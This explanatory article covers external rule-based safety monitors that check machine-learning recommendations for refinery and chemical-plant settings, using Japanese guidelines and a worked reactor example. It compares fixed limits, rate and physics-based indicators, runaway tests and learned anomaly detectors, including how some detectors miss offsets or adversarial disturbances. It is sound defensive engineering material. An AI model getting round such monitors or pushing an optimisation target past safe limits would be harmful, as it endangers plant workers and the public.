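# External safety monitors for machine-learning recommendations in industrial plants

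## What is an external safety monitor, and where does it sit in a plant?

An external safety monitor is a layer of conventional, rule-based logic between a machine-learning system and the industrial plant that uses it. Refineries and chemical plants have begun to use machine learning to recommend operating parameters, the quantities a plant can set, such as a feed rate, a temperature setpoint or a valve position. The machine-learned software that produces these recommendations is called the ML component. Its recommendations may appear on an operator's screen or go straight to the control system. The monitor checks whether the equipment is approaching a dangerous condition, and it limits, replaces or stops any recommendation that could lead to one.

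The idea took its present form in *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The first edition appeared in November 2020. The council calls the monitor an "external safety mechanism". Its definition assumes much that plant engineers already know, so this section first describes the older layers of control and protection.

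### Control and protection before machine learning

Take an invented reactor, an illustration with round numbers and not a real unit. Material flows through it continuously, and the contents are so well mixed that one temperature describes them all. Each kilogram of feed releases 1,000 kJ of heat the moment it enters. Coolant at 20 °C carries heat away, at 125 kJ per minute for every degree by which the reactor is hotter than the coolant. The temperature settles where the heat released equals the heat removed:

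T = 20 + 1,000 × feed / heat removal

Here T is in °C, feed in kg/min and heat removal in kJ/min per °C. A feed of 7.5 kg/min releases 7,500 kJ a minute. Dividing that by the heat removal of 125 gives 60 degrees above the coolant, so the reactor sits at 80 °C. The reactor responds slowly because the vessel and its contents absorb 5,000 kJ for each degree of warming. An extra kilogram of feed per minute raises the temperature by only 0.2 °C in the first minute, and the reactor takes 40 minutes to get about two-thirds of the way to its new steady temperature. This invented reactor leaves out two behaviours that make real heat-releasing reactors more dangerous. Their reactions speed up as they warm, and unreacted feed can build up in a cool vessel and react later in a rush.

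In normal operation, a basic controller reads the feed flow, compares it with a setpoint and moves a valve to close the gap. If the temperature climbs to 90 °C, an alarm alerts the operator, who can cut the feed or check the coolant. At 100 °C, an interlock (an automatic action triggered when a measurement reaches a set limit) closes the feed valve. If the pressure still rises, a relief device (a spring-loaded valve or a disc that bursts) opens and vents the vessel. A monitor added to this plant would act at 88 °C, before the alarm, interlock or relief device.

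| Temperature | Steady feed that would produce it | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 7.5 kg/min | Normal operation |
| 88 °C | 8.5 kg/min | Monitor limit |
| 90 °C | 8.75 kg/min | Alarm to the operator |
| 100 °C | 10 kg/min | Interlock closes the feed valve |

Engineers call these successive defences layers of protection. Each added layer makes an unprotected event less frequent. For example, if something drives the reactor towards 100 °C once in ten years and the operator does not catch it, an interlock that fails on one demand in 50 reduces the frequency of unprotected events to one in 500 years. This calculation holds only if the interlock's failure is independent of whatever caused the demand.

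Plants carry out a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find out what the layers must protect against. A team of engineers and operators goes through the design section by section and applies guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure. For example, "more feed" to the example reactor might come from a valve stuck open or a mistyped setpoint. The team records each cause, its consequences, the existing safeguards, and what to add if those safeguards seem inadequate. The resulting table of deviations is the natural place to look for the quantities a monitor should watch. An ML component adds a line to the table, because a wrong recommendation is another possible cause of "more feed".

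Engineers specify how reliable a safeguard must be, which a HAZOP alone does not settle, by assigning each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 (the lowest) to 4. For a function that seldom has to act, such as the interlock at 100 °C, the level corresponds to an average probability of failure when the function is needed. SIL 1 covers 1 failure in 10 demands to 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter. The level applies to the whole chain of thermometer, logic and valve, so even with flawless logic the function fails if the valve sticks. SILs belong to functional safety, the discipline of protections that depend on equipment acting correctly when needed. According to 中央労働災害防止協会's *機能安全活用テキスト* (2018), a Japanese textbook, the discipline grew out of European discussions of safety control in plants and railways, and its basic standard, IEC 61508, followed in 1998.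 A companion standard, IEC 61511, applies it to the process industries.

### What an ML component adds, and why testing does not settle its safety

A basic controller holds a setpoint but does not choose it. Operators and, in part, older optimising software have done that, and it can be hard. The Liaison Council describes a refinery that switches from one crude oil to another about every three days. Each time, an experienced operator spends roughly half a day adjusting more than ten parameters at once, and a wrong move can damage equipment. The engineering company Chiyoda Corporation built an ML component for this task that presents values to the operator in real time. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tried out actions in a simulator of the plant and adjusted itself towards those that earned a higher score. The score rewarded such things as saving energy and losing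 less product.

In the example reactor, the ML component would recommend the feed rate. More feed means more product, so a score based on output favours higher feed rates, which bring the reactor closer to the temperatures at which the protections act. The council warns that pursuing an optimisation target to the limit may reduce a plant's stability.

Errors in such a component differ from errors in ordinary control software because the component extracts its rule from data, whereas a programmer writes an ordinary rule down and a reviewer can read it. According to the council, the extracted rule can be wrong because there was too little training data, because the model fits that data too closely, or because the plant has changed since, among other reasons. It concludes that 100 per cent accuracy is difficult in principle, since data are only samples of reality. Samples are also scarcest near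 the equipment's upper limits, where they matter most. For the optimisation of plant operation, the council assumes training in a simulator, because real measurements can hardly cover operation near those limits. The component therefore learns about the dangerous region from a simulation that may itself be wrong there.

More testing gives only limited assurance. Passing 300 independent test cases without an error shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that a component errs in fewer than about 1 case in 100. A plant that takes a recommendation every five minutes takes 288 a day, so an error rate just under that bound would still allow nearly three bad recommendations a day. The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test, and a plant's conditions change whenever it switches products or undergoes maintenance.

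The council recommends relying less on the ML component for safety and combining it with existing systems, so that no one assigns it safety functions it cannot perform. A monitor is one of the things it can be combined with.

### The Japanese definition

The guidelines came about because Japanese plant owners had no accepted way to tell whether machine learning was reliable enough. Their plants were ageing and short of safety staff, and machine learning looked useful. One owner told the ministries that it would leave only unimportant equipment to AI, but that such equipment might not need maintenance. A working group of plant operators and experts in safety and AI met from April 2020 to March 2021. It adapted the guidelines, including the idea of an external safety mechanism, from a general guideline on machine-learning quality by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science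 and Technology.

The Fire and Disaster Management Agency announced the first edition of the guidelines to prefectural fire authorities on 17 November 2020. The notice, 消防庁's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドライン等の送付について* (2020), is legally advice, so it doesn't require any plant to install a monitor. The second edition followed in March 2021. The first change listed in the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* is a clearer account of how the assessment of AI relates to HAZOP and similar studies.

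Other groups have since used the guidelines. Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022) proposed that developers whose AI technology has no field data yet check it against the guidelines' record form. In *原子力分野の AI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発*, 河合, 小野寺 and colleagues, who work on nuclear plants, based their own draft on the guidelines.

The definition packs several conditions into one sentence, and each of them excludes something.

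The mechanism may be software, such as a few lines of logic in the control system, or hardware, such as a separate box with its own sensor. If it is software, the Liaison Council asks for special attention to its independence from the ML component.

An external safety monitor works in series or in parallel with the ML component. In series, the recommendation passes through the monitor on its way to the plant. In parallel, the monitor takes its own inputs and produces its own result while the ML component is computing, and a later step gives the monitor's result priority over the recommendation.

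An external safety monitor "monitors and corrects undesired output of ML components", and the council explains correcting as limiting or overwriting that output. If the ML component recommends 9 kg/min for the example reactor, which would then settle at 92 °C, a limiting monitor reduces the value to 8.5 kg/min. An overwriting monitor substitutes a value of its own, such as the 7.5 kg/min already in use. Elsewhere the council adds that a monitor can stop the output when it leaves a certain range or contradicts another system. Software that only records bad recommendations for engineers to study next week meets only the monitoring half of this condition.

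Last, and most important, engineers must be able to assess the mechanism as sufficiently safe by existing methods, those of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. The council points out that the relevant part of IEC 61508 prescribes development techniques for each SIL instead of a failure probability, because such a probability is hard to set for software. Confidence in the monitor therefore depends on how people specified, wrote, reviewed and tested it. That process suits a short rule with a stated threshold but not a network with a million learned weights, so a monitor built from such a network would bring back the problem it was supposed to solve.

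"External" here means outside the ML component. The council still counts the monitor as one of the non-ML parts of the wider ML-based system. The interlock and the relief valve are outside that system.

### Three paths to the plant

The council draws the arrangement as three parallel paths, each running from an input on the left to the plant on the right.

Along the top path, the ML component processes input A and issues an output, which leads to a decision. The drawing allows for several degrees of human involvement in that decision.

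The middle path contains the external safety mechanism. It takes input B and does its own processing, for which the council suggests rule-based indicators or inspection equipment. Its result joins the top path just before the final decision, at a step labelled as overwriting and correction by logic. The council puts the mechanism in this position whatever the degree of human involvement, so a plant with an attentive operator still needs a separate monitor.

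The bottom path is separate from the other two. Input C feeds the independent safety system, such as an interlock or an alarm system, which acts on the plant through an alarm or a shutdown. The council defines such systems as those that keep the equipment safe regardless of what the ML-based system receives, computes or outputs.

In the example reactor, input A might be a few dozen measurements of temperature, flow and feed quality. Input B could be the reactor temperature and the recommended feed, and input C could be a reading from a second thermometer wired to the interlock. Although the inputs are labelled separately, two of the paths in a real plant may well share a thermometer, and a false reading from it can then affect both.

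### Two jobs for one monitor

One of the council's worked cases, "optimization of operation", clarifies what the middle path has to compute. An ML component reads data on equipment, environment and production, and presents the best operating parameters to an operator. The council assumes an external safety mechanism that "determines whether the current equipment condition has reached a risk level" and also monitors the ML component's output parameters. These are separate tasks, though the council mentions them together. The first, the state check, assesses the equipment's current condition. The second, the proposal check, assesses a recommendation before it takes effect.

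The council's safety targets for this case make the same distinction. The target for the whole system is to avoid operating conditions beyond the equipment's allowable safety specifications. The target for the ML component is to keep the parameter settings within the range that corresponds to those specifications. The two targets are not equivalent, because a setting that is harmless one day can produce a bad condition on another.

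The example reactor shows why neither check can replace the other. Suppose it is running steadily at 80 °C and the ML component recommends a feed rate of 10.5 kg/min. The state check would pass, since 80 °C is well below its 88 °C limit. But at that feed rate, the temperature would settle at 20 + 10,500/125 = 104 °C, above the interlock temperature. The proposal check would reject the change immediately, while a monitor with only a state check would allow it and first react about 16 minutes later, when the temperature passed 88 °C.

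Now suppose that deposits have fouled the cooling surface and heat removal has dropped from 125 to 100. The ML component still recommends 7.5 kg/min. A proposal check that uses the old value of 125 predicts 80 °C and approves the recommendation, but the reactor will heat to 20 + 7,500/100 = 95 °C, above the alarm temperature. Only the state check can detect this, because it reads the actual temperature.

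Designers in other fields have also split the monitor's work. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British defence laboratory Dstl, build their safety monitor for autonomous systems with ML parts from an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard.

### Borderline cases

The Liaison Council explicitly says that an interlock is not a monitor and places it on the bottom path, although an interlock also compares a measurement with a limit and acts. At 100 °C the interlock shuts the feed valve whether the heat came from a bad recommendation, an operator's typing error or a failed coolant pump. The monitor acts only on the recommendation. It can cut the feed that the ML component recommends, but it cannot overrule an operator who has switched to manual control. A plant that relabelled its interlock as a monitor would gain no protection and would be counting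 the same protection twice.

An alarm doesn't meet the definition either, because it only announces a problem and leaves a person to correct it. The council's drawing puts alarm systems in the same group as interlocks. A warning that only appears beside the recommendation on the operator's screen isn't a monitor for the same reason, but if the logic behind the warning also withholds the recommendation, that logic is a monitor.

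A range limit inside the ML software is better regarded as good practice within the ML component than as an external monitor, although it might fit the definition read literally. Suppose a programmer adds a final line that cuts any recommended feed above 8.5 kg/min down to 8.5. The line is conventional code, runs in series after the model, and corrects its output. But the same program runs both the model and the limit, so one crash or careless update can disable both, and an assessor would struggle to vouch for the line without vouching for everything around it. The council's call for independence also supports excluding such limits, as does its treatment of limits on the component's output range as a matter of the component's own quality.

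The same rule qualifies as an external monitor if it is in the plant's control system, where engineers maintain it separately and assess it by the usual methods. It is then about the simplest monitor one can build, but it is incomplete. A fixed cap of 8.5 kg/min would have stopped the jump to 10.5 kg/min but done nothing about the fouled cooler.

The council is firmest about using a second ML model to check the first. It holds that redundancy from several ML components is currently difficult to secure, and it assesses models that vote on an answer as one component. Two models trained on the same plant data may share a blind spot, in which case their agreement proves little. Even a second model trained on quite different data would fail the last condition of the definition, because the conventional methods cannot show that it is reliable. A conventional system running alongside the ML component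 does count as an external safety mechanism, provided someone has confirmed that the system is reliable.

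## How does the monitor judge that equipment is approaching a risk level?

The state check calculates a risk indicator, a quantity with a threshold that shows how close the equipment is to a dangerous condition. In its drawing of the optimisation case, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes describes this step as "Judge if the risk goes too big" without naming a quantity or threshold, so designers have to choose both. The options range from a single comparison with a fixed number to a running heat balance, and they behave very differently in the example reactor.

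Suppose the reactor is running at 80 °C when its feed jumps from 7.5 to 10.5 kg/min and stays there. The temperature heads for 104 °C along the curve

T = 104 − 24 × e^(−t/40)

where t is the time in minutes since the jump. If nobody intervenes, the reactor passes 88 °C after about 16 minutes, the alarm at 90 °C after 22 and the interlock at 100 °C after 72. The calculations below assume a perfect thermometer until the discussion turns to noise.

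### A fixed limit and its margin

The simplest indicator is the measured value itself. The monitor acts when the temperature reaches a threshold, here 88 °C, set below the dangerous value. This needs only one sensor and one threshold, and an assessor can check the logic in a few minutes. In the example, the monitor would act after 16 minutes, about 56 minutes before the interlock.

A fixed limit doesn't distinguish a reactor holding steady at 87 °C from one passing 87 °C as it heats up. Fixed limits also miss faults that leave every reading in its usual range. The Liaison Council describes a power plant that constantly monitors upper and lower limits on its equipment and still has unexpected shutdowns from abnormalities those limits don't catch.

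The dangerous value usually comes from the equipment's design limits, such as the highest temperature a vessel can safely withstand, or from the hazard study (HAZOP). Another source is the integrity operating window, the range a process variable should stay within so that pressure equipment lasts its intended life. The American Petroleum Institute explains how to set these windows in RP 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021).

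RP 584 classifies limits by how quickly exceeding them causes damage, according to Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020). Beyond a critical limit, equipment deteriorates rapidly, typically within hours to days. Exceeding a standard limit causes damage over weeks or months, and informational limits concern long-term damage. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives acidic conditions at the top of a crude-oil distillation tower as an example of a critical limit, because they can corrode the metal quickly.

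A monitor needs these slower limits as well as the fast ones, because an ML component could find a setting that saves energy and keeps every temperature well below its design limit but still corrodes a pipe for months. The monitor should also count the hours spent beyond a standard limit, since the harm depends on duration.

The margin below the limit has to cover everything that can happen before a correction takes effect:

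threshold = limit − measurement error − fastest expected rise × (detection delay + response time)

Suppose the aim is to keep the example reactor from reaching its interlock at 100 °C. The thermometer may read 1 °C low, detection takes 3 minutes, and an operator needs 15 minutes to make a correction. If the fastest expected rise is 0.6 °C a minute, the reactor can gain 10.8 °C in those 18 minutes. Subtracting that rise and the 1 °C thermometer error from 100 °C gives a threshold of 88.2 °C, rounded down to 88 °C. An automatic monitor that responds within one minute of detection could wait until 96.6 °C, but then the operator's alarm at 90 °C would sound first.

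The threshold depends heavily on which temperature rise counts as the fastest, which the hazard study should establish. If the coolant stopped altogether, the reactor would warm by 1.5 °C a minute. The same formula would then put the threshold at 72 °C, below the normal operating temperature, so the monitor would intervene all the time. No fixed threshold can give an operator 15 minutes in that case, so the interlock has to handle it.

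### Rate of change and time to limit

A rate indicator divides the change between two readings by the time between them. With a threshold of 0.3 °C a minute, it would trip at once in the example, because the temperature initially rises at 0.6 °C a minute. But the rise slows as the reactor nears 104 °C. After 28 minutes, at 92 °C, the rate drops below 0.3 °C a minute and the warning clears, although the reactor is still heating toward the interlock temperature. A rate indicator would also miss a cooler that fouls over a month.

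Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added artificial disturbances, modelled on cyberattacks, to recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real liquid-sodium test loop, then ran 11 detectors on the results. One detector, which scores how fast readings change and how much they fluctuate, showed a related weakness. On the sodium loop, it did no better than chance at spotting a constant offset, because an offset leaves the differences between readings unchanged. It also rated sensors frozen at a wrong value as less suspicious than healthy ones, which always carry some noise. Detectors that compare levels caught the frozen sensors easily.

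Combining level and rate gives the time to limit:

time to limit = (limit − value) / rate

At the start of the example, the estimate is (100 − 80) / 0.6, or 33 minutes, less than half the true 72 minutes. At 88 °C, the temperature is rising more slowly, at 0.4 °C a minute, and the estimate is 30 minutes, while the reactor has 56 minutes left. A monitor that acts when the estimate reaches 30 minutes would therefore act at the same moment as one using the fixed limit, and a monitor set to 35 minutes would act at the start of the example.

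The straight-line estimate is too early here only because this reactor heats more slowly as it warms. Such estimates can cause unneeded interventions. After a jump to 9.5 kg/min, the first estimate would be 50 minutes to the interlock, but the reactor settles at 96 °C and never reaches it. Real heat-releasing reactions can instead heat faster as they warm. If the rate began at 0.6 °C a minute and doubled every ten minutes, the first estimate would still be 33 minutes, but the reactor would reach 100 °C in 17.

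### Quantities calculated from physics

Often the quantity that matters is one that no instrument measures directly, and the monitor has to calculate it. A centrifugal compressor, for example, goes into surge when too little gas flows through it for the pressure it is producing. The flow then reverses in violent pulses. The usual indicator is the distance from surge:

distance from surge = (actual flow − surge flow) / surge flow

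The surge flow comes from a curve that engineers measure or calculate for the machine. If surge begins at 10,000 m³ an hour at the present pressure ratio and the flow is 11,000, the distance to surge is 10 per cent. Because the surge flow changes with the pressure ratio, a fixed flow limit would be either too strict or too loose. The indicator fails if the curve is out of date, for instance because the gas has become lighter.

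For a corroding pipe, the time to limit is the measured wall thickness minus the minimum safe thickness, divided by the corrosion rate. An 8 mm wall with a 5 mm minimum that loses 0.5 mm a year has six years left. This estimate can miss a deep pit between the points inspectors measured, and the corrosion rate can change when the plant starts processing a different crude.

Furnace tubes show most clearly why the calculation is worth the trouble. The hot metal can fail while the fluid inside looks normal. To a first approximation,

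metal temperature = fluid temperature + heat flux × thermal resistance

If a fluid is at 350 °C, the heat flux is 40 kW per square metre and the thermal resistance adds 1 °C per kW per square metre, the metal is at 390 °C. If a layer of coke (solid carbon deposits) triples the resistance, the metal reaches 470 °C while the fluid stays at 350 °C. The monitor needs an estimate of the coke layer to calculate the metal temperature, or thermometers on the tube to check it.

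The example reactor has a physical indicator of its own. Its heat capacity of 5,000 kJ/°C divided by its heat removal of 125 kJ/min per °C gives 40 minutes, and the temperature at which it will settle is

final temperature = T + 40 × rate

At the moment of the jump, the formula predicts 80 + 40 × 0.6 = 104 °C, and the prediction stays at 104 °C throughout. The monitor could act immediately, and the warning would not clear while the danger remained. The formula's weakness is that the 40 minutes assumes a clean cooling surface. If heat removal suddenly fell to 100 with the feed at 7.5 kg/min, the formula would at first predict 92 °C and only gradually approach the correct 95 °C. Because a physical indicator depends on accurate equipment data, it makes sense to keep the fixed limit as well.

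### Early warning of runaway reactions

A runaway begins when a reaction that speeds up as it warms releases heat faster than the cooling can remove it. If unreacted material builds up in a vessel that receives one reactant gradually, the reactor starts to behave as if everything had been loaded at once, and according to *Divergence criterion for runaway detection*, the cooling might then lose control of the reaction.

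Several tests look for the start of this process without a model of the chemistry. Thomas and Bowes proposed one in 1961: the temperature must be rising and the rise must be accelerating. Hub and Jones's derivative test of 1986 adds the coolant temperature Tc and gives a warning when both of these hold:

d²T/dt² > 0 and d(T − Tc)/dt > 0

The test signals thermal runaway when the reactor's temperature curve bends upwards and the gap between the reactor and coolant temperatures grows. It needs only two temperature measurements. According to *Numerical and Experimental Comparison of On-Line Methods for Detection of Thermal Runaway* (Molga and Lewak, 2012), its derivation assumes a constant cooling surface, so the test applies only to batch reactors, which operators fill once and leave to react.

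The divergence test comes from the mathematics of chaotic systems. Strozzi, Zaldívar and colleagues, in *On-Line runaway detection in batch reactors using chaos theory techniques*, developed it on simulated batch reactors, and Zaldívar, Cano and colleagues (2003), in *A general criterion to define runaway limits in chemical reactors*, extended it to continuous ones. For a reactor described by its temperature T and the fraction X of material that has reacted, the divergence is

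∂(dT/dt)/∂T + ∂(dX/dt)/∂X

When several reactors are in almost the same condition, the region of possible conditions they occupy shrinks while the divergence is negative and grows once it turns positive. Small differences can then develop into very different outcomes, so the change of sign serves as the warning. Plant operators rarely know a reactor's equations, so the method reconstructs the region from successive temperature readings and checks whether its volume is growing.

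Neither test would have helped in the example. The temperature rise slows from the start, so Hub and Jones's first condition isn't met, except perhaps for one sample at the jump. The divergence stays at −125/5,000, or −0.025 per minute. Both results are correct, because the reactor is stable. But it is still heating towards a dangerous temperature, so a runaway test can't replace a temperature limit.

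Noise is a more serious problem on real equipment. In *Investigation of models for online runaway detection*, Schmidt, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ran all three tests on a reaction between acetic anhydride and methanol in a 1.7-litre laboratory reactor. With the published thresholds of zero, tiny temperature fluctuations set off so many warnings that normal operation and runaway looked almost alike. The team then heated and cooled the reactor without a runaway and used the measurements to raise the thresholds. They set the divergence threshold at 1.5 times the largest value measured.

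| Test | False alarms in a normal run, original threshold | With the raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Bowes | 935 | 246 |
| Hub and Jones | 824 | 29 |
| Divergence | 2,921 | 5 |

The divergence test gave fewer false alarms but was also slower. In a separate run, Schmidt and colleagues switched off the cooling unit, and the mixture peaked at 156 °C six minutes later. The Hub and Jones test gave its first warning after 42 seconds. The divergence test responded only 72 seconds before the peak, when 80 per cent of the time had passed. A monitor that has to start emergency cooling would probably need the faster test, even if it gives a few more false alarms.

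These results cast doubt on the recommendation of divergence in *Performance of Runaway Detection in a Batch Reactor using Thermal Runaway Criteria* (Kouhili, Vernières-Hassimi and Estel, 2022). Its simulations of six cooling faults gave average delays of 38 seconds for Thomas and Bowes and 65 seconds for divergence. Kouhili and colleagues still preferred divergence, arguing that it avoids the noise from calculating derivatives. But with unfiltered measurements from a real vessel, divergence produced the most false alarms of the three criteria until Schmidt and colleagues adjusted its threshold.

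Maestri, Omodeo Salè and Rota (2021), in *Early warning monitoring of exothermic batch reactions*, avoid second derivatives and use a heat balance. Their indicator is the share of the reaction's heat that the coolant is carrying away:

Ψ = 100 × heat removed / (heat removed + heat warming the contents)

The monitor can calculate both terms from the reactor temperature, the coolant's flow rate and its inlet and outlet temperatures, given the heat capacities. A value below 50 means that more of the heat is warming the contents than leaving with the coolant. Maestri and colleagues acknowledge that 50 is an arbitrary dividing line, though typical reaction data support it. To limit false alarms, they have the monitor estimate how hot the batch would get if all cooling stopped and the remaining material reacted. The monitor calls for emergency action only if that temperature also exceeds the allowable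 maximum. For example, if full reaction would heat a batch by 120 °C, a half-reacted batch at 90 °C could reach 150 °C.

In the example reactor, Ψ would start at 71 and rise towards 100, so this test would give no warning either. The test is meant for batch reactors, and Maestri and colleagues say it is unsuitable when the temperature peaks too soon after the reaction starts.

In *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, Ball (2012) uses the production of nitroglycerine and the explosive RDX in continuous reactors to argue that criteria which ignore a system's dynamics can miss oscillations that grow into a runaway. A stability analysis of the particular reactor should therefore determine which test is used.

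With a perfect thermometer and no intervention, the indicators would have behaved as follows after the feed jump.

| Indicator and threshold | First warning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 88 °C | 16 minutes | Stays on |
| Rate, 0.3 °C/min | At once | Clears after 28 minutes, at 92 °C |
| Time to 100 °C, 30 minutes | 16 minutes | Stays on |
| Calculated final temperature, 100 °C | At once | Stays on |
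| Hub and Jones | None, except perhaps one sample at the jump | Off |
| Divergence above 0 | None | Off |
| Ψ below 50 | None | Off |

### From noisy readings to one risk level

Thermometer readings contain random error. If each reading can be off by 0.2 °C either way, two readings a minute apart can produce a false rate of 0.4 °C a minute, which is above the threshold in the example. Calculating the rate over ten minutes cuts that error to 0.04 °C a minute, but the rate warning would then come about 5 minutes after the jump instead of at once. Averaging the temperature itself over ten minutes would delay the 88 °C warning from 16 minutes to 21. Designers have to include these delays in the margin.

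Noise also makes a warning switch on and off repeatedly when a value stays near its threshold, which engineers call chatter. In *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Dynamic Risk Management in the Chemical Industry*, Tamascelli (2024) used machine learning to predict chatter. The standard remedy is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for switching the warning on and off. The example monitor might switch on at 88 °C and off only below 86 °C. If the gap is too wide, the monitor keeps restricting the plant long after the danger has passed.

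A monitor with several thermometers must combine their readings. Maestri and colleagues suggest at least two inside the reactor, both as a backup and to average out noise. But if the reactor is at 92 °C and one of two thermometers has stuck at 80 °C, the average is 86 °C and the monitor doesn't act. With three thermometers, it can take the middle reading, or act when two of the three exceed the threshold. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reading falsely high, a monitor that acts on any one of them would act wrongly about 3 per cent of the time, and one that requires two would do so about 0.03 per cent of the time.

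Indicators with different units are harder to combine. One approach is to give each indicator a level. Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) describes coloured zones of this kind, with green for conditions that give the best equipment life and yellow for conditions that could shorten it without an immediate safety risk.

Some designs combine all the indicators into a weighted score, which can hide one dangerous value among several good ones. If the example reactor's temperature is scored from 0 at 80 °C to 100 at the interlock, it scores 95 at 99 °C. If three other indicators, such as pressure and coolant flow, each score 10, the equally weighted average is only 31, even though the reactor is one degree from a shutdown. Using the highest individual level as the overall level avoids this. A weighted score can still be useful for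 spotting several small deviations that occur together, as long as it can only raise the overall level.

### Fixed rules against learned detectors and forecasts

All of these indicators require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A learned anomaly detector instead fits a model to records of normal operation and flags readings that deviate from it. The power plant with the unexplained shutdowns adopted one, and the Liaison Council's illustration of the case shows signs of trouble three days ahead. *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (2024) also argues for alarm systems that combine many variables, because they could catch rare events that nobody had anticipated.

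In Blakely's experiments, a simple limit alarm produced no false alarms but missed many disturbances. Its median detection rate across disturbance types was zero at the three milder of four severity levels and only 11 per cent at the most severe. Most of the disturbances stayed within the alarm's limits, so they did not trigger it.

Learned detectors are an improvement only if they do better at a false-alarm rate that people can tolerate. Blakely calculates that a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent means about three false alarms a day, and 1 per cent means about 29. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 1.14 per cent for a deep autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input that flags what it reproduces badly, compared with 1.67 per cent for a simpler version. At one decision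 every 30 seconds, the lower rate would still mean about 33 false alarms a day.

At the stricter rate of 0.1 per cent, the better of Blakely's two neural detectors flagged at least 89 per cent of disturbed samples for two of seven simulated disturbances. On the real sodium loop, neither detector flagged more than 12 per cent for any of the nine disturbances. Older statistical methods, which mostly check whether readings still vary together as usual, flagged nearly all samples for seven of the nine. These methods also fit a model to data, but the model is much simpler and an engineer can inspect it.

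In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), Hartung and colleagues compared thirty methods on a standard simulated chemical process and two pilot plants. According to Blakely's summary, scores on the pilot plants fell far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. Real data for training and testing are scarce because companies rarely share them. *NoBOOM*, which includes records from a running BASF process, describes itself as the first collection of real chemical-process datasets for anomaly detection.

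However, the sodium loop record in Blakely's comparison was almost all steady operation, with no startups or shutdowns. He expects learned models to do better in plants that spend much of their time changing from one condition to another. A refinery that switches crude every three days is such a plant, so his results do not show which kind of detector would suit it.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a detector's value as a monitor, because an accurate detector can be slow to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, found that the one best at separating normal from abnormal behaviour took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. For one type of disturbance it took 323 steps, while the fastest detector took 73 but was barely better than chance. Molga and Lewak saw a similar delay in a laboratory reactor. The divergence test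 warned after 1,000 seconds, while a small neural network warned after about 2,000, some 300 seconds before the temperature peaked. That network dates from 2012, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

A monitor can address the delay directly by forecasting. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) uses a safety metric, a number that is negative while a requirement holds and reaches zero when the system violates it. For the example reactor, the metric could be T − 100, which starts at −20. A learned model predicts the range of values the metric may take over the next few moments, and the monitor acts on the worst value in that range. The method worked well in simulated aircraft taxiing and driving. Unlike a straight-line forecast, the model could reflect a rise that slows down or speeds up, provided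 that the training data included such cases.

Work on batteries suggests that predicting hazards with a trained model is still far from reliable enough for a plant safety function. *Regime-Aware Physics-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Using Thermo-Mechanical Signals* (2026) trains a model to estimate the probability of a runaway within 60 seconds and warns when that probability exceeds one half. The study's target is a detection rate above 85 per cent. A system that just met this target would miss about one runaway in seven, whereas SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows no more than one failure in ten demands.

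The case for fixed rules is currently stronger when the monitor can change a recommendation. An engineer can work out beforehand when a rule will act, as with the reactor above, and assess it by the conventional methods that the Japanese definition requires. A learned detector is more useful as an additional source of warnings. It could alert an operator, or switch the rule to a stricter threshold while something looks unusual. A false alarm would then reduce production somewhat, and if the detector missed a problem, the original limit would still apply.

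## How does the monitor check a proposed operating parameter?

The proposal check has to judge a temperature the plant hasn't reached yet, whereas the state check reads the current one. The simplest method compares each proposed parameter with a minimum and a maximum. A more thorough method simulates the plant and works out how it could return to a safe state. Simpler methods miss more unsafe proposals but are easier to assess, so it makes sense for a monitor to run several methods in turn, starting with the simplest.

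Training the ML component to respect limits doesn't replace this check. Reinforcement learning can penalise violations, but according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the conventional method only caps their expected total. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) argues that process plants need stronger guarantees that hold throughout operation. For example, a reactor that averages 82 °C may still have spent ten minutes at 100 °C.

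### A permitted range for each parameter

The simplest proposal check compares the recommended value with a lowest and a highest permitted value, and rejects or trims any value outside that range. For the example reactor, the highest permitted value is 8.5 kg/min, at which the temperature settles at 88 °C. If the range starts at 5 kg/min, a recommendation of 8.0 kg/min passes and one of 10.5 kg/min fails.

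An engineer calculates the allowed range of feed rates from the equipment's limits and a set of assumed conditions. The upper limit of 8.5 is based on a clean cooling surface and coolant at 20 °C. With the fouled cooler from earlier, a feed of 8.5 would pass the check, but the reactor would settle at 105 °C. The monitor can also block a safe feed. With coolant at 10 °C, it would block a feed of 9.5 even though the reactor would settle at 86 °C.

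The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes asks plants to confirm that their raw material, such as the type of crude oil, stays within the expected range. It also asks them to check the ML component's output under different conditions, such as the start and end of a reaction. A monitor could likewise keep a separate range for each crude or reaction phase, though someone would have to make sure the monitor used the right one.

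In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let language models propose settings for a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. The reactor's temperature setpoint may range from 325 to 340 K, and the interlock acts at 348 K. Even so, they warn that a setpoint within its range doesn't guarantee that the plant stays within safe limits afterwards.

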